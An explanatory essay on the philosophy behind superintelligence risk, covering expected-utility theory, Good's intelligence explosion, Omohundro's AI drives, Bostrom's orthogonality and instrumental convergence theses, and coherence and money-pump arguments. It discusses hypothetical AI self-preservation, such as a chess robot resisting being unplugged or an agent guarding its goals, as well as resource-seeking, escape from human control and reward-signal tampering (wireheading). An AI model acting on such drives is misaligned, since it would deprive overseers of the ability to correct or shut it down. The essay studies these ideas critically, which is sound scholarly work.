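# Instrumental rationality, self-improvement and utility maximisation in models of superintelligence

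## Where the picture of a self-improving goal-maximiser comes from

Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. The definition doesn't include goals or self-improvement, but much of the influential writing on the subject describes an agent that chooses the best means to its goals, weighs possible outcomes by their probability and value, and rebuilds itself to do this better. This picture developed between the 1940s and the 2010s from ideas in economics, statistics, computer science and philosophy. Its parts have separate origins and rest on separate arguments, so a reader can reject one without rejecting the others.

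### Agents, goals and expected utility

An agent here is anything that takes in information and acts on it, such as a person, a firm or a chess program. An agent's final goals are the things it pursues for their own sake, and its instrumental goals are the things it pursues because they help it achieve something else. For a student who learns Portuguese only to read Pessoa, learning the verb tables is an instrumental goal and reading Pessoa is a final one, or closer to one. Instrumental rationality is choosing effective means to one's goals, whatever those goals are, including harmful ones.

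Goals conflict, and acts have uncertain results, so a bare list of goals does not settle what to do. A utility function fills the gap by assigning a number to each outcome, higher for the outcomes the agent favours more strongly. In the formulation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, the expected utility of an act A is then a weighted sum over its possible outcomes o:

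EU(A) = Σ P(o given A) × U(o)

Here P(o given A) is the probability that o happens if the agent does A, and U(o) is the utility of o. For example, a bet on a fair coin might pay 10 on heads and cost 4 on tails. If utility equals money, the bet's expected utility is ½ × 10 + ½ × (−4) = 3. Refusing it has an expected utility of 0, so an agent that maximises expected utility accepts.

Utility is usually not the same as money. Daniel Bernoulli pointed out in 1738 that a rich man may sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for an even chance of 20,000, while a pauper should refuse the same bet. Utility need not be selfish either. Someone who would rather give to charity than dine lavishly has a utility function that ranks the gift higher.

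A utility function also has to capture the size of the gaps between outcomes, as well as their order. Suppose the chance of rain is 60 per cent, and a walker gives utility 10 to staying dry without an umbrella, 5 to staying dry with one and 0 to getting wet. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has 4, so taking it is better. If the utilities are instead 8, 4 and 2, the order of the outcomes is the same, but leaving the umbrella is now better, with an expected utility of 4.4 against 4 for taking it.

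### How the picture came together

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed where such numbers could come from. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944) they proved that if someone's preferences among gambles obey a short list of axioms, then there is a utility function whose expected value that person's choices always maximise. The person doesn't have to calculate anything, only to choose consistently. Von Neumann and Morgenstern were writing about people in markets and games, not machines. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), an entry on rivals to the theory they founded, describes that theory as the prevailing account of instrumental rationality, though it faces challenges over infinite values, goods that are hard to compare, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk.

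The idea of runaway self-improvement has a different source, and it did not originally involve a utility function. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, I. J. Good (1965), a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human being, however clever. Good reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

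That argument does not depend on what the machine wants. Good mentioned motive only in an aside about a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one for fear of losing its job. He replied that the machine could gradually improve itself instead. He guessed that the first such machine would contain a vast artificial neural network and would learn from positive and negative reinforcement, much as a child does. Good did discuss maximising expected utility, but in a passage about perception and communication, where he warned that a reasoner must also allow for the effort of thinking.

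The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro joined the two lines of thought. In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007), he argued that self-improvement makes systems converge on the kind of design that von Neumann's economics describes. He made the argument more compactly in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), published in a conference volume in 2008, and in a ten-minute talk on that paper, whose transcript he published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009).

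The talk begins by defining an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal, whatever the goal and whatever the system's internal design. Such a system gains a great deal by improving its own algorithms, because a better algorithm helps it from then on. But a careless change could alter its goals, so it has reason to work out exactly what they are and represent them explicitly as a utility function.

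A self-improving system also has reason to make its preferences consistent, since inconsistent ones waste resources. Omohundro's example is a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and who could drive in circles for ever without ending up better off. Markets and natural selection weed out an inconsistency only once a rival exploits it, whereas a system that inspects its own design could look for all its inconsistencies before then.

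Omohundro concluded from this that such systems would tend to guard their utility functions, avoid destruction and acquire resources. Even a chess-playing robot would resist being unplugged, because it could not play chess while switched off. Omohundro called these tendencies drives, by which he meant that they will be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gave the argument a philosophical form that borrows less from economics. It uses "intelligence" to mean something like instrumental rationality, or "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". It defends the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a superintelligence might care only about the digits of pi. It also defends the instrumental convergence thesis, that agents with very different final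 goals would share some instrumental ones, such as staying in existence and gathering resources. Someone who knows only that an agent is highly intelligent can therefore predict some of what it will do to pursue its final goals, but little about what those goals are.

Bostrom credited Omohundro with the idea behind convergence but disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. People file their tax returns for good instrumental reasons, for example, without feeling a drive to do it. The two also disagree about consistency. Bostrom observed that an agent that never expects to meet a cunning bookmaker loses little by holding some incoherent beliefs, and saves effort by not correcting them. His 2014 book brought both theses to a much larger readership. Brundage (2015), in a review for the journal *Futures*, judged it clearer, more rigorous and more comprehensive than the earlier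 literature.

Eliezer Yudkowsky had been writing about self-improving AI since the early 2000s at the Singularity Institute, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. The institute thought the danger lay in indifference. Even without malice, AI systems might have other uses for the scarce resources humans need to survive. Good had written that the intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) treated this as an open question about returns on investment, asking whether a system that uses its intelligence to become more intelligent gains enough to keep the process going. Growth models try to answer that question. Yudkowsky considered separately whether an explosion would be good or bad, which in his view depends strictly on the AI's goals. In the same year, MIRI's *Five theses, two lemmas, and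 a couple of strategic implications* (2013) divided the picture into five factual theses, only one of which was the intelligence explosion.

These writers often stated their assumptions openly. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012), another paper from the institute, says in a footnote that "we do not have in mind today's reinforcement learning agents". Such agents learn from a reward signal and, according to the footnote, have no goal except to maximise expected reward. The paper instead assumes a future design with "a utility function that encodes value for states of affairs".

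Both designs maximise something, but a reward maximiser can increase its reward by tampering with the signal, which researchers call wireheading. An agent whose utility function concerns the world gains nothing that way, because the world stays as it was. Muehlhauser and Helm also doubted that reward maximisers could become superintelligent, since a system that does not model itself cannot protect or improve its own hardware. Good's guess had been closer to the reward maximisers they set aside, and reinforcement has since become a standard part of training large AI models.

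### The argument as a chain

Assembled from these writers, the argument has four steps. None of them sets it out in quite this form.

1. Intelligence is skill at reaching goals, so a superintelligence would be extremely good at reaching whatever goals it had.
2. An agent with that much skill would maximise expected utility, or come very close to it.
3. An agent that maximises almost any utility function would seek resources and seek to improve itself, because both help with almost any goal.
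4. Self-improvement compounds: each improvement makes the system better at finding the next, until it has left its makers far behind.

Adding the orthogonality thesis, which allows the goals to be anything, gives an agent that competes with people for things they need and may not care about people at all. Each step of the argument depends on the one before it much less closely than it appears to when the argument is written as a list.

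Suppose self-improvement runs into diminishing returns and there is no intelligence explosion. People could still build, over decades, agents capable enough to gather resources and resist being switched off. But progress would be slower, which removes much of the reason to expect one system to get ahead of everyone else. Now suppose that explosive improvement is possible but that capable systems have no tendency of their own to seek resources or upgrades. Good's argument would still hold, because engineers could tell their machines to design better machines, but there would no longer be a reason to expect conflict.

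Exact maximisation matters less than its prominence in this literature suggests. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, derives resource-seeking from the maximising of expected utility, but his argument depends on the premise that most goals require physical and computational resources. That premise also holds for an agent that settles for good-enough plans.

Some of the more extreme conclusions do require a maximiser. Bostrom imagines an agent whose only final goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, an expected-utility maximiser could keep acquiring resources to recount them, because each count makes it slightly more probable that there really are 32 and, if using resources has no downside for the agent, no other act has higher expected utility. An agent satisfied with being almost certain would stop. Without maximisation, the argument still implies that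 agents have a use for resources, but not that an agent with a modest goal would want unlimited resources.

The argument depends on highly capable systems having goals that they pursue across varied circumstances, whether or not this is called intelligence. Muehlhauser and Helm themselves dropped the definition of intelligence and wrote of a "machine superoptimizer", partly because people associate "intelligent" with honesty and other good traits. If highly capable systems had no such goals, they would have no use for the resources, and only Good's point about machine design would remain.

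Omohundro's version runs partly in the opposite direction, because the prospect of modifying itself is one of the things that turn a system into a consistent utility maximiser. Doubts about whether AI systems would choose to modify themselves therefore also weaken the case that they would maximise expected utility, although the argument from circular preferences does not need self-modification.

### Definition, prediction and idealisation

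"A superintelligence maximises expected utility" can do three different jobs, and a good deal of the quarrelling over it comes from mixing them up.

The claim that an agent maximises expected utility is sometimes close to a definition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, contemporary decision theorists typically treat utility as a measure of preference, so one outcome has more utility for an agent than another just when the agent prefers it. If an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms, saying that it maximises expected utility only redescribes those preferences. Bostrom also stipulates what he means by "intelligence". Definitions can be awkward or misleading, but experiments can't refute them, and no prediction follows from a definition alone.

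Taken as a prediction, the sentence means that AI systems will in fact come to behave this way as they grow more capable. Omohundro meant it so. Evidence bears on it directly, and the human record is not encouraging, since expected utility theory makes faulty predictions about people in many real situations. (That record leaves open whether people *should* choose as the theory recommends.)

An idealisation is a deliberate simplification, like the physicist's frictionless plane. To test one, we check whether the conclusion still holds when we restore what was left out. Muehlhauser and Helm write about a single AI "for simplicity" while granting that several might improve at once and compete. Bostrom notes that the usual formal models of the value of information assume agents that cannot see one another's inner workings, an assumption that often fails in practice.

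The other steps in the argument also divide into definitions and predictions. By definition, Good's ultraintelligent machine can design machines better than any person can. The definition does not guarantee that it could design a machine better than *itself*, or establish how much better that machine would be, so these are predictions. The claim that it would seek resources is also a prediction, and the simplest version assumes an idealised case in which the agent has no serious rivals. Bostrom concedes that rivals would complicate the agent's reasons in ways that nobody yet fully understands.

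The claim that real intelligence includes wisdom is an objection to the definition. Calling a highly capable system unintelligent because it lacks wisdom would not make it safer. No physical computer can work out the expected utility of every possible act, which refutes the literal prediction but not the use of utility maximisation as an idealisation.

Defenders of the picture make the opposite mistake when they derive a forecast from a definition or a theorem. After explaining the expected utility theorem, Omohundro told the audience, "Let's now proceed on the assumption that all AIs want to be rational". The theorem describes the choices of a consistent agent. Whether AI systems will become consistent depends on how people build them and how much inconsistency disadvantages them. Omohundro himself expected them to become consistent provided that removing their irrationalities did not take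 too many resources.

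## Intelligence defined as instrumental rationality

The argument that superintelligence would be dangerous starts from a definition of intelligence as skill at reaching goals. Philosophers and social scientists studied this skill, under the name of instrumental rationality, long before anyone applied the idea to machines. They disagreed about how much of reason it covers, and that disagreement bears on whether a superintelligence could have a pointless or monstrous goal.

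### Means, beliefs and ends

Way's *Instrumental Rationality* gives the example of someone who decides to give up smoking. It would be rational for them to stop buying cigarettes and spend less time around smokers, and irrational to take no steps to quit. These judgments don't depend on whether giving up is a good idea.

Epistemic rationality concerns belief. Wallace and Kiesewetter (2024), in *Practical Reason*, describe two systems of norms, one for what to believe given the evidence and the other for what to do. A person can follow one and violate the other. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), a woman who wants a gin and tonic reaches for a bottle that she thinks contains gin but that contains petrol. Her choice fits her desire and her belief, but if she ignored the smell, she failed epistemically.

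The same entry describes a madman who wants above all to start a nuclear war and knows which button will start one. His beliefs are true and his means are effective, so any fault in his reasoning must lie in his goal. Desire-based theories hold that what people have reason to do depends on what they want, so the madman ought to intend to press the button. Value-based theories hold that it depends on what is worth achieving, so presumably he ought not to.

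David Hume is the usual authority for the desire-based side. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) he argued that reason alone never moves anyone to act. A walker can work out by reason that a bridge is rotten, but he stays off it because he doesn't want to drown. Hume concluded that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger. *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* says the view that instrumental rationality is the whole of practical rationality is "often pinned on Hume", but he may have given reason an even smaller role. He thought it no more contrary to reason to prefer one's own lesser good to one's greater, which suggests that even people who knowingly spoil their own plans are not failing in reason.

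The sociologist Max Weber classified what people do rather than what they have reason to do. In *Economy and Society*, published after his death in 1920, he called action instrumentally rational when people use their expectations about things and other people as means to ends they have calculated. He called it value-rational when they act from a belief in the value of that kind of conduct for its own sake. A conscript who refuses to fight, knowing that his refusal won't shorten the war, is acting value-rationally. A goal-based theory can account for his refusal by counting "not fighting" among his final goals, but it doesn't explain how he came to hold that goal, which may have taken most of his thinking.

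Bostrom's use of "intelligence" includes prediction as well as planning, so it also covers much of epistemic rationality. An agent with badly mistaken beliefs would seldom achieve its goals. His usage does not include evaluating the goals themselves.

### Legg and Hutter's measure

In *Universal Intelligence*, the computer scientists Legg and Hutter (2007) expressed this idea as an equation. They surveyed definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

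In their model the agent and its environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and wins a dollar for each correct guess. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess one head. A better learner would keep count of the results, notice if the coins were biased and change its guess.

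An agent's universal intelligence is its expected reward in each environment, weighted and summed over all of them:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, which can be anything that turns a history of observations, rewards and actions into a next action, including a person. The sum runs over every computable environment μ whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen reference computer.

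Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about a millionth. Legg and Hutter chose this weighting to reward agents for using Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. They point out that the right way to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 in an intelligence test is with 10, even though a certain fourth-degree polynomial also fits the sequence and continues it with 58.

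The measure favours breadth, so IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which can only play chess, would score very low, below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment it might be in, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and always takes the action with the greatest expected future reward. Adopting the measure therefore means accepting that perfect intelligence is perfect maximisation of expected reward. It does not settle whether real machines will come close to this ideal, and no computer could run AIXI itself, because no program can compute K in general.

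Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence gives an agent no credit for judging its ends. The environment supplies the reward, so an agent that stopped when it saw that its reward came from hurting someone would score lower. Environments that reward cruelty carry the same weight as equally simple ones that reward kindness. Legg and Hutter put the reward outside the agent for a technical reason, which was to stop a perfect agent from wireheading.

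They also leave out the cost of thinking, which is the starting point for theories of bounded rationality. An absurdly large look-up table of precomputed answers would score as well as an elegant program that behaved identically. Understanding, consciousness and emotion count only in so far as they affect performance, though Legg and Hutter allow that emotions might. (Social critics of how people have defined intelligence have a different complaint, about whose abilities the definitions favour.)

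The weighting is open to dispute. Changing the reference computer can change which of two agents counts as more intelligent. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, welcome the attempt to tie intelligence to performance in many environments, but they know of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler environments are more likely than complex ones. Without some such weighting, there is often no single answer to which agent is better at reaching its goals. There is near-consensus that nobody should choose an act if another does at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in some. But among the remaining acts, one will do best in some states and another in others, and according to Dominitz and Manski there is no uniquely optimal way to choose between them. Their framework, like Legg and Hutter's, takes the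 objective as given.

### The orthogonality thesis

Defining intelligence as skill at achieving whatever goals an agent has leads readily to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. Bostrom allows for a few exceptions. A system with very low intelligence might not have enough memory for a very complex goal, and an intelligent system with an urgent desire to be stupid might not remain intelligent for long. The thesis is only about what is possible, and does not imply that all combinations are equally likely or that engineers could easily give a machine any goal they liked.

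The standard test case is the paperclip maximiser, an imagined superintelligence whose only final goal is to maximise the number of paperclips. In the usual story, it turns the whole world into paperclips, including people. The orthogonality thesis is only the claim that extreme intelligence would not prevent a system from having this goal. The story's outcome depends on further premises about resources and power.

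Hume's theory of motivation supports the thesis. If beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act, a machine could learn every truth, including any truths about right and wrong, and still want nothing but paperclips. Bostrom did not want the thesis to depend on Hume's theory, so he described ways it could hold even if some beliefs do motivate action. The machine's standing desire for paperclips might be strong enough to override those beliefs, or the machine might become extremely intelligent without ever acquiring them. It might even work so differently from human minds that it has nothing corresponding to beliefs and desires.

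Bostrom also distinguished intelligence from rationality in any richer sense. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares normally about his future pains, except that he is indifferent to any that will fall on a Tuesday. The man would therefore choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom took no stand on whether it was, because the man could be a brilliant planner either way.

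In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong wrote that the word "intelligence" had too many connotations. He thought "efficiency" or "instrumental rationality" would better describe what the thesis concerns, and kept the usual vocabulary only because it was well established. His terms make the thesis much less surprising, since few people would be astonished that a highly efficient algorithm can have a silly goal. Nobody expects a cruise missile's trigger to block detonation because people will die, and Armstrong asked whether an "ultra-smart bomb" would be any different. His "efficiency" isn't quite what Legg and Hutter measure, because he means solving problems with limited knowledge and resources.

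Armstrong concedes that the orthogonality thesis is false if taken literally, because some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence and others are too complicated to use, such as one that would take five planets' worth of material to write down. He defends a restricted version, that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other final goal. He argues that anyone who denies this must hold that there is some goal no efficient real-world algorithm could have. They must also hold that a society that badly wanted to build an algorithm with that goal would fail even with a million years and huge resources, and that every possible programme of reinforcement learning would fail too.

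It is hard to believe that a highly intelligent agent would have making paperclips as its goal, but the argument shows only that such an agent is possible. It gives little evidence about which goals the first advanced systems will have. Armstrong thought designers should take the orthogonality thesis mainly as a warning not to count on intelligence to produce good goals.

### General and instrumental intelligence

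Calling intelligence "efficiency" makes the orthogonality thesis easier to accept, but it is then less obvious that a merely efficient system is the thing people have reason to fear. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, made this into an objection. They reconstruct the standard argument from two premises:

1. People could realistically build a superintelligent AI, and they would not be able to control it.
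2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.

Müller and Cannon examine an argument that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk, which here means a risk of human extinction. They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. The first premise, which they call the singularity claim, is plausible for general intelligence, the kind humans have, at a much higher level. The second, the orthogonality thesis, is plausible for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a goal without examining the goal. The conclusion does not follow if the word changes meaning between the premises.

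Müller and Cannon then try using one meaning of intelligence in both premises. If both concern general intelligence, the orthogonality thesis becomes doubtful. Someone brought up to care only about counting grains of sand could reflect on that goal and give it up, so an intellect that greatly exceeds ours should be able to do so too. If both concern instrumental intelligence, the singularity claim becomes doubtful. DeepMind's program AlphaGo was already superhuman at Go but posed no threat. To become dangerous, such a program would have to take into account factors beyond the board, such as the effect of its electricity supply on whether it wins. Müller and Cannon regard this ability to widen the frame as a mark of general intelligence. An adult playing chess with a child uses it when she decides that the point is for both of them to enjoy the game, and lets the child win.

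Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved program, AlphaGo+++. On the standard account, it can work out that it cannot win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. Yet it apparently cannot work out that it should avoid stabbing its opponent because that would hurt her, or that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon see no principled reason why it could have the first kind of thought but not the second.

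Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that a superintelligence could consider any thought that people can, but would not necessarily accept it, because intelligence also involves rejecting falsehoods. For example, greater intelligence does not make a system more likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese. Similarly, if "utility" means games of Go won, the claim that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal, is false, and a Go-playing program would be right to reject it.

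The thought about stabbing combines a fact with an instruction. AlphaGo+++ would know that stabbing hurts, if only because it needs to predict how people will react, but the instruction to refrain follows only for a system that already gives some weight to pain. Müller and Cannon also say the program could not have the thought that consistent goals are better than inconsistent ones, although Omohundro had argued that a self-improving system would reach that conclusion for instrumental reasons.

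Häggström next considers a paperclip maximiser that does reflect on its final goal and wonders whether to preserve ecosystems instead. It would need a standard by which to compare the two goals, and the only one it has is the number of paperclips. By that standard, switching is a mistake except in odd cases. For example, a more powerful AI might threaten to smash the maximiser and destroy every paperclip it comes across, but promise to maintain a mountain of 10^17 paperclips if the maximiser adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. The maximiser would then change its goal because doing so would lead to more paperclips. Since all of this reasoning serves a goal, Häggström sees no need for a second kind of intelligence, and he uses the instrumental kind in both premises.

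Häggström is right that the ability to reflect on a goal does not by itself lead a system to change it. But his argument assumes a system with a single final goal that governs all its deliberation, including deliberation about that goal. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors once asked him why a paperclip maximiser could not come to see that ecosystems matter more. Häggström answered that a system that did so would never have been a paperclip maximiser, only something with a more complicated goal. He admits to "a bit of circularity" in this answer, which makes the goal stable by definition and leaves open whether anyone will build a system that fits the definition.

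People do not fit the model of an agent with a single fixed goal, because they have many goals, hold them vaguely and sometimes revise them. Häggström attributes this to confusion about what we want, and Bostrom similarly suggests that people often let their values drift because they don't know precisely what those values are. The goals of an AI system that picked up a jumble of them in training might be just as unstable. But Müller and Cannon give no reason to expect that these goals would change for the better, and people have reasoned their way into fanaticism as well as out of it. Following a suggestion by Armstrong, Häggström pictures the goals of a system that reflects on them as moving along a path that might settle at any of many points, at one of a few, or always at the same one. In any of these cases, the system could end up with harmful goals unless every path ends at good ones.

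The charge of invalidity therefore fails. "Intelligence" can mean general intelligence throughout, provided that some generally intelligent systems would keep, or arrive at, goals that conflict with human survival. A system could also do great damage before reflecting on its goals. The first premise is that superintelligence *would* escape human control, but there is a risk even if it only might. Müller and Cannon are still right that the paperclip maximiser's single-mindedness is an assumption about its design and does not follow from its superintelligence.

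### Whether a superintelligence would have to be moral

A bolder objection is that every sufficiently intelligent system would end up with good goals. Häggström calls the conditions for this the "Moral Realism Tall Order". They are that objective moral truths exist, as moral realists hold, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and that learning them would move the agent to act on them, as moral internalists hold. Häggström is sceptical, but he thinks it reasonable to give the combination some probability and to lower one's estimate of the risk accordingly.

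Even then people might not be safe. Häggström recalls that Bostrom's 2014 book discusses the possibility that the true morality is hedonistic utilitarianism, which holds that only the balance of pleasure over suffering matters. A perfectly moral superintelligence would then have strong reasons to rearrange all available matter, including human brains, into whatever yields the most pleasure per kilogram. Bostrom suggested a compromise in which humans keep the Milky Way and the rest of the accessible universe is used to produce pleasure.

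Dung points out in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that moral realism and internalism are both reasonably popular. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, about 65 per cent of specialists in metaethics, the study of what morality is, accepted or leaned towards realism, and about 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism. Few may hold both views, since realists are more likely than others to reject internalism.

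Dung grants, for the sake of argument, the strongest kind of internalism, on which anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is necessarily motivated to do it. Consider an amoralist, such as a professor of ethics who writes excellent papers and gives sound advice but feels no inclination to act on any of it. Strong internalists usually accept that such a person could exist, but say that she uses the word "ought" without really meaning it and so does not sincerely judge that she ought to do anything. They would have to say the same of a superintelligence that declares killing wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips. Dung calls this "not comforting", since internalism does not rule out such a machine and implies only that it never made a genuine moral judgement.

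Constitutivists try to derive moral norms from agency itself, so that the norms bind anyone who acts, whatever they want. Wallace and Kiesewetter describe a Kantian version. Armstrong mentions another, from Alan Gewirth's *Reason and Morality* (1978). András Kornai has proposed this version as a starting point for work on the morality of AI. Gewirth argued, roughly, that anyone who acts for a purpose must value their own freedom and well-being, because they need both to act. They must therefore claim a right to both, and consistency requires them to grant the same right to every other agent.

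A paperclip maximiser could accept the first step, since it cannot make paperclips if someone stops or damages it. But it is hard to see why it must *claim a right* to freedom from interference and damage when it could simply protect itself. Even if the argument worked, it would show only that the maximiser was violating a norm to which its own agency committed it. Agents can violate such norms, as in Wallace and Kiesewetter's example of weakness of will, where a person reads a mystery novel for another hour while judging that they should get back to their conference paper. A constitutivist might reply that a system that ignores the norms altogether is not really an agent, but such a system would still make paperclips.

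Dung also discusses Peter Railton's suggestion that, as minds develop, learning to respond to the moral features of a situation and learning to respond to its other features may depend on each other. Railton cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths as evidence. A system that lacked moral sensitivity might then be worse at much else. Dung answers that moral reasoning is an ability, whereas the orthogonality thesis is about goals, and a system can be excellent at working out what it ought to do without caring. To refute the thesis, according to Dung, one would have to show that a system needs particular final goals to have or learn certain problem-solving abilities. Railton's hypothesis could perhaps become such a claim if it turned out that learners must care about other people to acquire some skills.

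Dung thinks current AI research gives some reason to doubt any such link. With reinforcement learning, engineers can train a system to earn more or less any reward that is not too rare. Some systems trained on video games have become highly skilled at something pointless, moving in circles indefinitely to collect points instead of playing as their designers intended.

Dung leaves open whether training on almost any reward could also produce the broad competence of a superintelligence. Large language models learn to predict human writing before they receive any reward, and it is unclear what final goals, if any, this gives them. Reinforcement learning follows, but much of their ability comes from the earlier stage. The evidence that goals and abilities vary independently is therefore clearest for narrow game-playing programs and weaker for today's most general systems.

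## The argument that capable agents maximise expected utility

A game-playing program that moves in circles to collect points maximises its score because its designers trained it to. Omohundro and Yudkowsky expected any sufficiently capable agent to act as an expected-utility maximiser, whatever its design, because an agent that chooses in any other way can lose things it values and get nothing in return. Their argument uses a theorem about consistent preferences and a story about a dishonest trader, and most of the dispute is about whether the two can be combined.

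### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The theorem is about preferences among lotteries. A lottery is a set of outcomes with a probability for each, and a guaranteed outcome counts as a lottery with only one outcome. For lotteries A and B, A ≽ B means the agent likes A at least as much as B. If A ≽ B and B ≽ A, the agent is indifferent between them. If A ≽ B but not B ≽ A, the agent strictly prefers A, written A ≻ B. The lottery pA + (1 − p)B gives A with probability p and B otherwise.

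Von Neumann and Morgenstern's result is usually stated today with four axioms:

1. *Completeness.* For all A and B, A ≽ B or B ≽ A. The agent can rank any two lotteries, if only as equally good.
2. *Transitivity.* If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. An agent that likes tea at least as much as coffee, and coffee at least as much as cocoa, likes tea at least as much as cocoa.
3. *Continuity.* If A ≻ B ≻ C, there are probabilities p and q, both strictly between 0 and 1, such that pA + (1 − p)C ≻ B ≻ qA + (1 − q)C. The agent will give up B for a gamble between A and C if A is likely enough, and will keep B if C is likely enough.
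4. *Independence.* If A ≻ B, then pA + (1 − p)C ≻ pB + (1 − p)C, for every C and every p greater than 0 and less than 1. Mixing the same chance of some third thing into both options does not change which one the agent prefers.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function such that A ≽ B exactly when A's expected utility is at least as high as B's. Only the function's zero point and unit are arbitrary, as with temperature scales.

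The utilities come from the agent's preferences between gambles. Suppose a job-seeker's first choice is a post in Paris, followed by one in Leeds, then unemployment. If Paris has a utility of 1 and unemployment 0, and she is indifferent between Leeds for certain and a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of Paris and a 30 per cent chance of unemployment, then Leeds has a utility of 0.7. The axioms guarantee that exactly one probability of Paris makes her indifferent. They also allow her to replace Leeds with that gamble wherever it occurs, so an even chance of Paris or Leeds is as good to her as an 85 per cent chance of Paris and a 15 per cent chance of unemployment.

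This is a representation theorem, which shows that a utility function can describe preferences with a certain structure. It does not involve trade, loss or exploitation, and it gives no reason to satisfy the axioms. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, nevertheless presents it as a "coherence theorem" and as one answer to why agents would maximise expected utility. It can answer that question only when combined with a separate argument that agents will satisfy the axioms.

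### Money pumps

The best-known argument of that kind is the money pump, a series of trades in which an agent accepts every trade but ends up worse off by its own standards. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and has A and 100 pence. A trader offers C in exchange for A and a penny, and the agent accepts because it prefers C. It then pays a penny to swap C for B, and another to swap B for A. It now has A again, but only 97 pence. After 33 rounds of these three trades, it will have one penny left.

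People can arrive at such preferences naturally. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson imagines an academic in 1955 choosing between a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. He takes the more prestigious post when the salaries differ by $500, but the better-paid one when they differ by $1,000. He therefore prefers full to associate, associate to assistant, and assistant to full. A dean who charges $20 for each change of contract can take $60 from him and hand back the contract he started with.

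This pump fails if the agent knows which trades are coming. In the version with pennies, the agent can see that if it ever holds B, it will pay to get A back. Accepting the second trade would therefore leave it with A and 97 pence, and it prefers C and 99 pence. So it makes the first trade and refuses the second, having paid one penny for something it prefers to A.

Gustafsson's improved version works even on an agent with perfect foresight. The trader first offers to go away for a penny, leaving the agent with A. If the agent refuses, the trader offers B for A at no charge, and if it refuses that too, C for A. The agent reasons backwards from the last offer, where it would take C. At the second offer it would therefore be choosing between B and C, and would take B. So at the start it is choosing between B and A less a penny. It prefers the latter, so it pays a penny to keep A, which it could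 have kept for nothing by refusing all three offers.

Mongin (2012) points out in *The Extended Money Pump Argument* that the classic money pump covers only cycles of strict preference, while transitivity also rules out other patterns. Someone who cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, may be indifferent within each pair and still prefer three lumps to one. These preferences violate transitivity without forming a cycle of strict preference.

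### From exploitation to coherence

The argument drawn from Omohundro and Yudkowsky runs as follows:

1. An agent whose preferences are not coherent, meaning that they can't be represented as maximising expected utility, is open to exploitation or to some other pointless loss.
2. Sufficiently capable agents will not suffer such losses.
3. So sufficiently capable agents will have coherent preferences, and will act as if they were maximising expected utility.

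Omohundro said his 2007 paper derived expected utility from the absence of vulnerabilities instead of from axioms. Yudkowsky later compared the relevant theorems to many spotlights shining on the same mathematical structure. But none of the theorems usually cited establishes the first premise.

Leonard Savage's theorem and one by Ethan Bolker and Richard Jeffrey are representation theorems like von Neumann and Morgenstern's. Savage derives the agent's probabilities as well as its utilities from its preferences, but he too starts from axioms and does not show that an agent violating them can be exploited.

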